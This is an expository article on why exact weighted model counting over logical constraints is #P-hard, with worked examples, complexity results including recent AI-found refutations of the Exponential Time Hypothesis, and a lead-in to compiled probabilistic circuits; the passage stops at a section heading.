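# Why exact inference over discrete symbolic worlds is intractable, and how probabilistic circuits trade compilation cost against query speed

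## Possible worlds, weights and the cost of adding them up

Probabilistic inference under logical rules means calculating how likely something is when the uncertain facts are true-or-false statements and rules forbid some combinations of them. A diagnosis program may hold a probability for each possible fault in a machine, plus a rule that two of the faults exclude each other. A neural network may output a probability for every digit in every cell of a puzzle that has its own rules. An exact answer requires adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that obey the rules, a sum called the weighted model count (WMC). The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential work on every set of rules. Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore pursued knowledge compilation, in which a program rewrites the rules once, often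 slowly, as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Each later sum then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Whether this saves time overall depends on how large the circuit gets and how many sums are needed.

Neurosymbolic learning includes training neural networks whose outputs serve as the probabilities in a logical constraint or program. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) name two major challenges for the field. One is to ensure that the network's symbols have the meanings intended in the rules. The other is the amount of computation needed for symbolic inference, which may have to be repeated many times during training.

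### Worlds, clauses and weights

A variable here is a statement that is either true or false. A world assigns true or false to every variable, so n variables give 2^n worlds. Logicians call a world in which a formula is true a "model" of that formula, hence the name "weighted model counting". This sense of "model" is unrelated to machine-learning models, so "satisfying world" is the safer term. A constraint is a formula that is true in the permitted worlds and false in the forbidden ones. Most programs that process constraints expect them in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a CNF formula is an AND of clauses.

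Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A computer science department offers four courses: Logic (L), Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A). Every student must take Probability or Logic. Probability is a prerequisite for AI. Knowledge Representation requires either AI or Logic. In symbols the rules are P ∨ L, A ⇒ P and K ⇒ A ∨ L. An implication is true whenever its left side is false or its right side is true, so the CNF reads

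(P ∨ L) ∧ (¬A ∨ P) ∧ (¬K ∨ A ∨ L).

Nine of the 16 worlds satisfy it. The first clause removes the four worlds with neither Probability nor Logic. The second removes two more, in which the student takes Logic and AI without Probability. The third removes the world in which the student takes only Knowledge Representation and Probability.

Weights come next. A weight function w gives every literal a number. In most of the applications here the weight of a variable is the probability p that it is true, and the weight of its negation is 1 − p. The weight of a world is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted model count of a formula φ is the sum of these products over the satisfying worlds:

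WMC(φ; w) = Σ_{ω ⊨ φ} Π_{ℓ ∈ ω} w(ℓ)

Here ω stands for a world, ω ⊨ φ means that φ is true in ω, and ℓ runs over the literals of ω. Suppose a network outputs p(L) = 0.5, p(K) = 0.2, p(P) = 0.8 and p(A) = 0.5 for one student. The nine terms are then as follows, with 1 for a course the student takes and 0 for one they don't.

| L | K | P | A | Product of literal weights | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
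| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.2 · 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.5 | 0.04 |

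They add up to WMC = 0.81. The seven forbidden worlds hold the remaining 0.19. If someone tossed four biased coins with these probabilities to pick the student's courses, the result would be a legal enrolment 81 percent of the time. (With every weight set to 1 the same formula simply counts the satisfying worlds and gives 9.)

The product treats the four courses as independent, but the rules make them dependent. A conditional probability is the ratio of two weighted counts. The satisfying worlds that include Knowledge Representation have a total weight of 0.13, so the course's probability among legal enrolments is 0.13/0.81 ≈ 0.16, down from 0.2 before the rules apply. Kisa and colleagues imagine the department asking whether students more often meet the prerequisite for that course through AI or through Logic. With these weights, Logic is slightly more common, at 0.09/0.13 ≈ 0.69 against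 0.08/0.13 ≈ 0.62 for AI. The two probabilities sum to more than 1 because some students take both.

### Bayesian networks and training losses as weighted counts

Weighted counting is widely useful because problems that aren't written as clauses can be translated into them. One example is the Bayesian network, a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are random variables, each with a table of the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents. *Performing Bayesian Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (Sang et al., 2005) described an efficient translation of such networks into weighted counting problems. *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) surveyed variants of this translation and worked through one in full. Its small example network has a variable A with two values, and two variables that depend on it, B with two values and C with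 three. The encoding introduces one true-or-false variable for each of these seven values and one for each of the twelve table entries. Clauses force A, B and C to take exactly one value each, and they make a table-entry variable true exactly when the values it refers to are true. Of the 2^19 = 524,288 worlds, only 12 satisfy the clauses, one for each combination of values of A, B and C.

A table-entry variable has its probability as its weight when true, and every other literal has weight 1. The weight of each satisfying world then equals the probability of its combination of values. The weights of a variable and its negation no longer sum to 1, but the definition permits this. To find the probability that A has its first value and C its second, we set the weights of the values that contradict this to 0. Two worlds still have nonzero weight, 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.002 and 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.2 =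 0.018, so the count is 0.02. For a new question about the same network, the clauses stay the same and only the weights change.

Neurosymbolic training computes its loss from the same sum. The network's outputs are the weights, the task fixes the constraint, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the WMC, up to a constant factor. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the loss this way for constraints on a network's output. The loss is zero when the outputs are certain and satisfy the constraint, and it grows as probability moves to worlds that violate it. Other systems run a program on the network's outputs and supervise only the program's result. In *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), the probability of a result is a sum over all assignments of intermediate values from which the program computes that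 result. Each term is the product of the network's probabilities for those values. The constraint is then that the program's output equals the label.

### One training step

Take the course example again. The network receives data about a student and outputs the four probabilities; a program computes the count, 0.81, and the loss, −ln 0.81 ≈ 0.21. Gradient descent now needs to know how the count responds to each output. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, obtain the derivative by splitting the count on a variable x:

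WMC(φ) = w(x) · WMC(φ | x) + w(¬x) · WMC(φ | ¬x)

The notation φ | x means the formula with x fixed to true. Neither of the inner counts depends on w(x), and w(¬x) is 1 − w(x), so

∂WMC(φ)/∂w(x) = WMC(φ | x) − WMC(φ | ¬x).

The other three variables satisfy the rules with probability 0.95 when Probability is fixed to true and 0.25 when it is fixed to false, so the derivative is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. For Logic it is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18, for Knowledge Representation 0.65 − 0.85 = −0.20, and for AI 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02. Dividing each by 0.81 gives the derivatives of the logarithm. The loss reverses their signs, and backpropagation carries them into the network's parameters. The strongest push is towards predicting that the student takes Probability, because two of the three clauses contain P, and both hold whenever P is true.

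The derivatives are differences of weighted counts, so computing the gradient is no easier than computing the sum. But it need not take much more work, because a program that enumerates all the worlds can keep a running total for each literal and get every derivative from those totals after a single pass.

When the parameters change, so do the weights. Suppose an update moved only p(P), from 0.8 to 0.9. The count would rise by 0.07 to 0.88, and all nine terms in the table would change, because each contains the weight of P or of ¬P. In a real update all four outputs change together, and the next student in the batch has different outputs anyway, so the sum has to be recomputed each time. The list of satisfying worlds stays the same, since the same nine enrolments are legal for every student at every step. Work on the constraint before training can therefore save more computation than it takes,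 and Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, describe the usual practice as "compile once and evaluate often".

### What enumeration costs

Without such work, every sum requires visiting every world. To estimate how long this would take, we assume batches of 64 examples, 10,000 training steps, and a machine that processes 10^9 worlds per second. Training then requires 640,000 sums, one for each example in each step.

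| Variables | Worlds | One sum | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 nanoseconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 millisecond | 11 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 × 10^9 | 1.1 seconds | 8 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | 22 years |
| 50 | about 1.13 × 10^15 | 13 days | 23,000 years |

Enumeration is good enough for a constraint with 20 variables. With 30 it is inconveniently slow, though a cluster of machines would fix that. But a thousandfold increase in speed lets enumeration handle only ten more variables, since 2^10 = 1,024, and 40 variables is not a large problem. A single row of a Sudoku has 81 variables if each digit in each cell gets its own true-or-false variable.

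The obvious way to reduce the work is to skip the forbidden worlds. In the course example, this saves only seven of 16 visits, but many constraints forbid nearly all worlds. A standard benchmark in the field shows how much skipping them helps.

### Listing only the satisfying worlds

The benchmark is MNIST addition, introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018), a paper on a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digit images, 60,000 of them for training. The network receives two numbers as images, one image per digit, and outputs ten probabilities for each image, one for each possible digit. The training examples are labeled only with the sum of the two numbers, and a logical rule for addition links that sum to the digits.

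In the task's simplest form, with one digit per number, the label 13 fits six pairs of digits, from 4 + 9 to 9 + 4. Only one pair matches the images, but a single example isn't enough to identify it, so the loss has to include all six. The hope is that, over many examples with different sums, only the correct reading of each image will keep fitting the labels. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two-digit numbers, where 64 pairs sum to 135. Each further digit per number multiplies the options by about ten.

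Two four-digit numbers take eight images, which gives 10^8 digit worlds, each a choice of one digit per image. (A Boolean encoding would use 80 variables, with clauses that force exactly one digit per image.) The hardness paper by Maene and colleagues uses the example 1720 + 2196 = 3916. The first number can be anything from 0 to 3916, and the second is then fixed, so 3,917 digit worlds give this sum. Before training, a network that assigns probability 0.1 to every digit gives the correct label a probability of about 0.00004. Visiting only the satisfying worlds reduces the number of terms to add by a factor of more than 25,000, and these worlds are easy to find here by looping over the first number and subtracting it from 3916.

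The repair works for four digits but fails for longer numbers because the number of satisfying worlds also grows exponentially, though more slowly. Each digit added to both numbers multiplies the total number of digit worlds by 100 and the number of satisfying ones by about 10. *DeepProofLog* (2025) describes the usual way to build the training set, which uses each image once and yields 60,000/(2N) examples for N-digit numbers, rounded down. If the digits are random, the label of an average example has about two thirds of 10^N satisfying worlds. At a billion worlds per second, one pass over the training set would take a twentieth of a second for the 7,500 four-digit examples, about four minutes for the 3,750 eight-digit examples, and 42 years for the 2,000 fifteen-digit examples.

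A billion per second is also optimistic. Valentin and colleagues built an exact method that fixes one digit at a time and checks whether the digits fixed so far already determine the result. If they do, it accepts or discards all the worlds that share those digits at once. Their prototype needed 0.03 seconds of reasoning per training example for two-digit numbers, 0.48 seconds for three digits and 6.1 seconds for four, and it ran out of time at eight. Each added digit multiplied the time by 13 to 16, which is much closer to the growth in satisfying worlds than to the growth in all worlds. Pruning therefore helps, but the time still grows rapidly. At 6.1 seconds per example, a single pass over 7,500 examples takes nearly 13 hours.

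Addition also lacks a single fixed constraint, because each possible sum defines its own. Two N-digit numbers have 2 · 10^N − 1 possible sums, or 19,999 for four digits. With 7,500 examples, even the most common sum appears less than once per pass on average. Preparing a separate constraint for every label would therefore save computation only after a long time, if at all, unless the preparations share most of their work.

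Sudoku shows that listing every valid world can be impractical even when the constraints rule out almost all of them. A 9 × 9 grid has 9^81 fillings, roughly 2 × 10^77. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives the number of valid boards as 6.67 × 10^21, so only about one filling in 3 × 10^55 satisfies the rules. Few constraints used in practice can be much more selective than that. Yet a machine that already had the list of valid boards, and added up a billion of them per second, would need around 211,000 years for one sum. A printed puzzle avoids this because its clues leave a single solution. When the input is a photograph of a filled grid, the network supplies probabilities for all 81 cells, and every valid board can have some weight.

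A large number of worlds does not by itself make the sum intractable, because a program need not add the terms one at a time. In MNIST addition, it can work column by column from the right, as in school arithmetic. For each column, the program computes the probability that the digits so far match the label and leave a carry of 0, and the probability that they match and leave a carry of 1. Two possible incoming carries and 100 pairs of digits make at most 200 combinations per column, so four-digit addition takes at most 800 steps instead of a sum over 10^8 worlds, and fifteen-digit addition takes at most 3,000. *DeepProofLog* computes the probabilities this way. The result is exact, and at the same speed the computation takes well under a second instead of the 42 years.

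The shortcut works because only a single carry, 0 or 1, passes from one column to the next. In Sudoku, each cell must differ from 20 others, which makes 810 pairwise constraints, and a row-by-row count has to track which digits every column and box has already used. For constraints in general, exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which is strong evidence that an equally efficient regrouping does not always exist.

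## Why counting worlds is harder than finding one

No proof rules out that every constraint has a shortcut like carrying in addition. But a method that computed weighted counts quickly for every constraint would also quickly solve a huge range of other problems for which decades of work have found no fast algorithm, some of which look harder than finding a single satisfying world.

### Checking, finding and counting

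"Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), deciding whether a CNF formula has a satisfying world, where the world is the certificate. To show that the computer science department's rules permit some enrolment, it is enough to name one, such as Probability alone, and check it against the three clauses. A "no" has no obvious certificate, because it is a claim about all 2^n worlds.

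A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method for solving A using any program that solves B. Every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so SAT is NP-hard, and because SAT is also in NP, it is NP-complete. Even 3-SAT, in which no clause has more than three literals, is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore prove that P = NP.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the counting counterpart of NP. NP concerns whether a polynomial-time checker accepts at least one certificate, and #P concerns how many it accepts. A function f is in #P if there are a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial q such that, for every input x, f(x) is the number of certificates y of length q(|x|) for which V accepts the pair (x, y). When V is SAT's checker, f is #SAT, the number of satisfying worlds. A problem is #P-hard if every function in #P reduces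 to it. #SAT is #P-complete, which means that it is #P-hard and also belongs to #P.

Knowing the count settles SAT, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero. Getting the count from SAT answers is much harder. With a SAT solver that runs instantly, we can find a satisfying world over n variables in at most n + 1 calls. The first call checks whether the formula is satisfiable. We then fix each variable to true in turn, switching it to false if the rest becomes unsatisfiable. For a Sudoku row with 81 variables, that means at most 82 calls. To count with the same solver, the obvious method is to find a world, add a clause that forbids it, and repeat until no worlds are left. This takes ten calls for the course example, but the full Sudoku grid has 6.67 × 10^21 valid boards and would need one call for each, plus a final one. Nobody knows how to get an exact count from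 polynomially many SAT calls, and there is good reason to think it impossible.

### Easy to satisfy, hard to count

The gap between finding and counting is clearest where finding is trivial. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of literals. We can satisfy it by choosing any term that doesn't contain both a variable and its negation, and making all of that term's literals true.

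The negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula. Each clause turns into a term that describes how to break it. For the course rules φ = (P ∨ L) ∧ (¬A ∨ P) ∧ (¬K ∨ A ∨ L), the negation is

¬φ = (¬P ∧ ¬L) ∨ (A ∧ ¬P) ∨ (K ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬L).

Every world satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so

#φ = 2^n − #¬φ,

which here is 16 − 7 = 9. The rewriting takes a single pass over the formula. A fast program for counting the satisfying worlds of DNF formulas would therefore count those of CNF formulas as well, and would solve SAT and everything else in NP along the way. So #DNF is #P-hard, although a child could solve its yes-or-no version.

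Counting is harder because the terms overlap. The three terms above are true in 4, 4 and 2 worlds, which add up to 10, but the correct count is 7 because three worlds satisfy two terms at once. The textbook correction, inclusion–exclusion, subtracts the overlaps of pairs, adds back those of triples, and so on. With m terms, it may have to evaluate all 2^m − 1 non-empty groups of terms, so the work can still be exponential, over groups of terms instead of worlds.

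A similar gap appears in 2-CNF formulas, whose clauses have at most two literals. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable takes time proportional to its length, but counting its satisfying worlds is #P-complete. To decide satisfiability, a program treats each clause a ∨ b as two implications, ¬a ⇒ b and ¬b ⇒ a, and follows the chains. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable's truth implies its falsity and its falsity implies its truth. Counting is still #P-complete when every clause is an exclusion, such as a diagnosis program's rule ¬a ∨ ¬b that two faults can't occur together. Finding one satisfying world is then trivial, because the world without any faults satisfies every clause.

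A recent reduction makes the contrast vivid. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe how a polynomial-time program can turn any 3-CNF formula F into two 2-CNF formulas G₁ and G₂, each at most a constant factor longer than F, such that

#F = #G₁ − #G₂.

Two counts and one subtraction are thus enough to solve #3-SAT. A fast 2-SAT solver doesn't help here, because it can show that G₁ and G₂ are both satisfiable but not whether their counts differ, as they must if F is satisfiable.

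Valiant's first example of an easy decision problem with a #P-complete count was perfect matching. Given n workers, n jobs and a list of who can do what, a perfect matching gives each worker one job and fills every job. A program can find one in polynomial time by starting with a partial assignment and, whenever a worker is left over, reassigning others along a chain of swaps to make room. Counting the matchings is #P-complete. A Sudoku row has the same structure, with cells as workers and digits as jobs. If a network outputs ten or so candidate probabilities per cell, the difference between finding and counting hardly matters, but the exact probability that nine cells contain nine different digits is a sum over 9! = 362,880 matchings, called the permanent of the table of probabilities.

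### How far above NP counting lies

These examples show that counting can be hard where finding is easy, but they leave open how much harder counting is than NP's hardest problems. The best evidence on that is a theorem Seinosuke Toda published in 1991.

SAT is the problem of deciding whether there is a world in which a formula is true. Many natural questions nest a "for all" inside a "there is". One example is whether there is a circuit with at most 100 gates that agrees with a given larger circuit on all inputs. Someone given the small circuit still has to compare the two on 2^n inputs. Questions with any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all" make up the polynomial hierarchy (PH). NP is on its first level, the circuit question is on the second, and theorists generally believe that every level contains problems that the levels below it do not.

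Toda proved that a polynomial-time program could answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy if it had access to exact counts. In symbols, PH ⊆ P^#P, where the superscript means that the program can request values of #P functions. One request is enough. For questions with one quantifier, a count above 0 means that some world satisfies the formula, and a count of 2^n means that all worlds do. For nested quantifiers, Toda needed two steps. He first replaced the quantifiers with random choices followed by a question about whether a certain count is odd or even. He then removed the randomness by constructing one larger count. The program can read from its digits how many of the random choices led to an odd result.

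If a program could count exactly with polynomially many SAT queries, then by Toda's theorem it could also be used to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy with polynomially many SAT queries, and the hierarchy's higher levels would collapse to one just above NP. Most theorists would be astonished by such a collapse, which is the main reason to expect that even a perfect SAT solver would not be enough for efficient exact counting. This is evidence rather than proof. If P = NP, the entire hierarchy collapses to P, but it is unknown whether exact counting would become easy even then.

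### Fractional weights

Weighted model counting is #P-hard because counting satisfying worlds reduces to it. If every literal has weight 1/2, every world has weight 2^−n, so WMC(φ) = #φ/2^n, and multiplying by 2^n gives the number of satisfying worlds. Research papers often call the problem #P-complete, as Maene and colleagues do, but that term is loose because #P functions take only whole-number values, and a weighted count can be a fraction such as 0.81.

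The looseness does little harm, because fractional weights can't make the problem much harder than #SAT either. Suppose each course in the example has a box of ten tickets, and the share marked "take it" equals the network's probability for that course: five tickets for Logic, two for Knowledge Representation, eight for Probability and five for AI. There are 10^4 ways to draw one ticket from each box, and 8,100 of them give a legal enrolment. A program can check any draw quickly, so 8,100 is the value of a #P function, and the weighted count is 8,100 divided by 10^4. The same method works for all fractions with a known denominator, including the floating-point numbers that a neural network outputs.

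### Settling for an approximate count

Training a network rarely requires a highly precise count, so an estimate may be enough. The usual guarantee, called an (ε, δ)-approximation, is that the relative error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Relative error is the right measure here because the loss is the negative logarithm of the count. A 10 percent error in the count changes the loss by about 0.1, whether the count is 0.8 or 0.00004. An absolute error of 0.001 would barely change the loss at 0.8, but it is 25 times the count at 0.00004, which is roughly where an untrained network starts on four-digit addition.

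For CNF formulas, even this guarantee is intractable to achieve in general. An estimate with a relative error below 100 percent is zero exactly when the true count is zero, so a program that produced such estimates would decide SAT. In 1996 Dan Roth proved that approximation remains NP-hard for very restricted formulas, including some for which satisfiability is trivial to decide.

Exclusion rules show how this can happen. Suppose there are n possible faults, some pairs of which exclude each other, and let k be the size of the largest set of faults that can occur together. Finding k is NP-hard. Suppose we now replace each fault with t copies. Copies of the same fault are compatible, and copies of two different faults exclude each other if the original faults did. A compatible set of k faults then yields (2^t − 1)^k worlds, because each fault in it can appear as any non-empty selection of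 its copies. There are at most 2^n compatible sets of the original faults, so the total number of satisfying worlds lies between (2^t − 1)^k and 2^n · (2^t − 1)^k. With t = n + 2, the ranges for neighbouring values of k are more than a factor of three apart. An estimate within 50 percent of the true count would therefore determine k, even though a satisfying world is easy to find, since the world with no faults satisfies every rule.

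DNF formulas, by contrast, have an efficient approximation, which Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published in 1989. The negated course rules show how it works. Under the network's weights, the three terms have probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, which sum to 0.25. The program picks a term with a chance proportional to its probability, makes its literals true and draws the remaining variables at random according to their weights. It keeps the resulting world only if no earlier term is true in it, so a world that satisfies several terms is counted for only one of them. In the long run it keeps 76 percent of its samples, so the forbidden worlds have weight 0.76 · 0.25 = 0.19. With m terms, it keeps at least one sample in m on average, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to m.

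Applying this method to the negation of a CNF and subtracting the result from 1 can give a poor estimate when the CNF's count is small. It works well in the course example, but if the count is 0.00004, the negation has weight 0.99996, and a 1 percent error in that weight is 250 times the count. Subtraction preserves exact answers but not relative accuracy, so #CNF and #DNF are equally hard to compute exactly but differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate.

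With a SAT solver, approximate counting becomes feasible for CNF formulas as well. Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that polynomially many SAT calls are enough for an (ε, δ)-approximation, and as Maene and colleagues report, Supratik Chakraborty and coauthors reduced this in 2016 to a number of calls that grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. Modern versions add random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint applies to a random selection of about half the variables and requires that an even number of them (or an odd number) be true, which removes roughly half of the satisfying worlds. If a formula has a million satisfying worlds, about 61 remain after 14 constraints. A solver can list these one by one, and multiplying 61 by 2^14 gives about a million again. The program finds the right number of constraints by bisection, which works because more constraints leave fewer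 worlds, and this is why the number of calls grows only logarithmically. The ticket construction extends the method to fractional weights.

Approximate counting is only slightly harder than SAT, while exact counting is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Perfect matchings between workers and jobs are easy to find, and Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda gave a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that approximates their number without a SAT solver.

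| Type of problem | Finding one solution | Counting exactly | Approximating the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-hard |
| 2-CNF | linear time | #P-complete | NP-hard |
| DNF | trivial | #P-complete | polynomial time |
| Perfect matchings of workers and jobs | polynomial time | #P-complete | polynomial time |

### Gradients are no easier

Gradient descent uses the derivatives of the count, so one might hope to compute those and skip the count itself. Maene and colleagues proved that this can't help in general. As in the course example, each derivative is a difference of two weighted counts, WMC(φ | x) − WMC(φ | ¬x). For the opposite direction they add a dummy variable t and consider the formula φ ∧ t. Fixing t to true leaves φ, and fixing it to false leaves a formula that no world satisfies. Hence

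∂WMC(φ ∧ t)/∂w(t) = WMC(φ) − 0 = WMC(φ).

A program that computes exact derivatives for every formula could therefore compute every weighted count, so computing exact gradients is #P-hard. With the same dummy variable, Roth's result also applies to derivatives, so computing an (ε, δ)-approximation of the derivative is NP-hard. A randomized polynomial-time method for this approximation would give such a method for every problem in NP.

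A good approximate counter can also still give poor gradients. The derivative for the AI course was 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02. If each count may be off by 2 percent, the difference can be anywhere from −0.052 to +0.012, and an update based on it might push the network's output in the wrong direction. Computing a full gradient this way also takes two counts per variable.

Maene and colleagues object to settling for a small squared error, as much of the work on gradient estimation does. They argue that this seemingly easier standard means little when the true values are close to zero, because an estimator that always returns zero then meets it. Such an estimator would have a very low error in the first phase of training, but the network would learn nothing from it.

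### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted

#P-hardness is about polynomial time. It leaves a wide space between n^3 and 2^n, and for weighted counting that space matters: a method that took 2^√n steps would handle 900 variables with about 2^30 operations. For more than twenty years, researchers who wanted to exclude such methods relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. It states that there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and it became the basis of hundreds of lower bounds.

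The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by an internal AI model. OpenAI's preprint is *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and that the result has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Simpler proofs followed within weeks. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points to Shiva Kintali's simplified exposition of OpenAI's argument, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists an elementary refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass in its references.

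Both algorithms count satisfying worlds, which is more than the refutation required, so the counting version of the hypothesis, #ETH, falls as well. For clauses of at most k literals, with k fixed, Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O notation omits a constant factor in the exponent. But log log n grows more slowly than √log n, so the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH.

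*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) has five satisfying worlds. Because the clauses share x₂, a program can't count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply the counts. We can write each clause as a polynomial that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, then replace x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T) · x₂ + T · x₃, where T is a number we choose. Summed over all eight worlds, the product of the two polynomials is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the clauses share no variable and the sum is the product of two small counts, 3 · 1 = 3. The slope at T = 1 is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the true count.

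In the full algorithm, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and the program evaluates it at several values of T where the formula almost splits into small groups of variables. The program has to run through all possible values of the few quantities that still connect the groups. The derivatives take even more computation, because the formula splits this way only at the chosen values of T, not at nearby ones. OpenAI's analysis balances these demands so that the total computation stays below 2^(δn) for every δ > 0 once n is large enough.

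"Large enough" here means extremely large. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10^100 variables, and the proofs don't give a constant nearly that small. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3, the general bound beats the 2^n of plain enumeration only above 10^126 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Using the algorithm's own parameter settings, Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of its two versions performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

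Anthropic's algorithm isn't practical either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares the algorithm's proved bound with those of the best algorithms already known. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm has the better bound only beyond about 2^33858 clauses. Improvements to the construction lower this to around 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that no choice of constants can make algorithms of this type useful for general 3-SAT at realistic sizes. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) likewise predicts little practical change for simulating quantum circuits, a task that reduces to #3-SAT.

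The theory of counting has lost less than the headlines suggested. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older, weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. It states that no algorithm decides SAT for CNF formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. A counting version, #SH, assumes even less, since it rules out only fast counting. Brunner and colleagues show that #SH alone implies that no algorithm counts the satisfying worlds of 2-CNF formulas with n variables and m clauses in 2^((n+m)^(1−ε)) steps, even if each variable appears in only a few clauses. If #SH is true, the hoped-for 2^√n method doesn't exist, and worst-case counting takes very close to exponential time.

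The refutations also require a fixed limit on clause length. A rule such as "at least one of these 200 statements is true" can be broken into short clauses only by adding variables, and the running time then depends on the larger number of variables. For clauses of unlimited length, no one yet knows whether any algorithm decides satisfiability in time 2^((1−ε)n), up to a polynomial factor, for some fixed ε > 0.

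### P versus NP and the worst case

The other results of the autumn had little bearing on exact counting. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, catalogued in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Several entries in the computer science part concern counting, but they approximate the number of perfect matchings, bases of certain combinatorial structures, or tables of whole numbers with prescribed row and column sums. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that the release, if the proofs hold up, is more progress than the field had seen in three decades, and that none of it brings P versus NP closer to a solution.

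That question remained open at the end of November 2026. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no polynomial-time algorithm computes weighted counts for all formulas. Until then, any claim that no such algorithm exists is conditional. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97 percent before the refutation of ETH, 95 percent after it, and 96 percent after AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue. One obstacle is that three theorems, from 1975, 1994 and 2008, rule out whole families of proof techniques (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). If P = NP were proved, Stockmeyer's theorem would make approximate counting possible in polynomial time, though perhaps with impractical exponents, but whether exact counting is possible in polynomial time would remain open.

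All these results concern the worst case. #P-hardness means that no program is likely to be fast on every formula, but particular formulas may still be easy. Addition, for example, has a fast exact method even though the number of satisfying worlds grows exponentially. The weights also affect the difficulty. If all of a network's outputs are exactly 0 or 1, only one world has a nonzero weight, and the sum reduces to checking whether that world satisfies the rules. In a less extreme case, where a single way of satisfying the formula holds most of the probability, Maene and colleagues proved that the gradient becomes easy to approximate.

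Training also differs from the setting of the theorems in a more useful way, because the formula often stays the same. #P-hardness applies to a program that receives the formula and the weights together and has to compute one sum. It doesn't rule out spending hours on the formula in advance so that every later sum takes a millisecond, provided the result of that preparation is small enough to store and evaluate.

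## How a compiled circuit computes the sum in one pass

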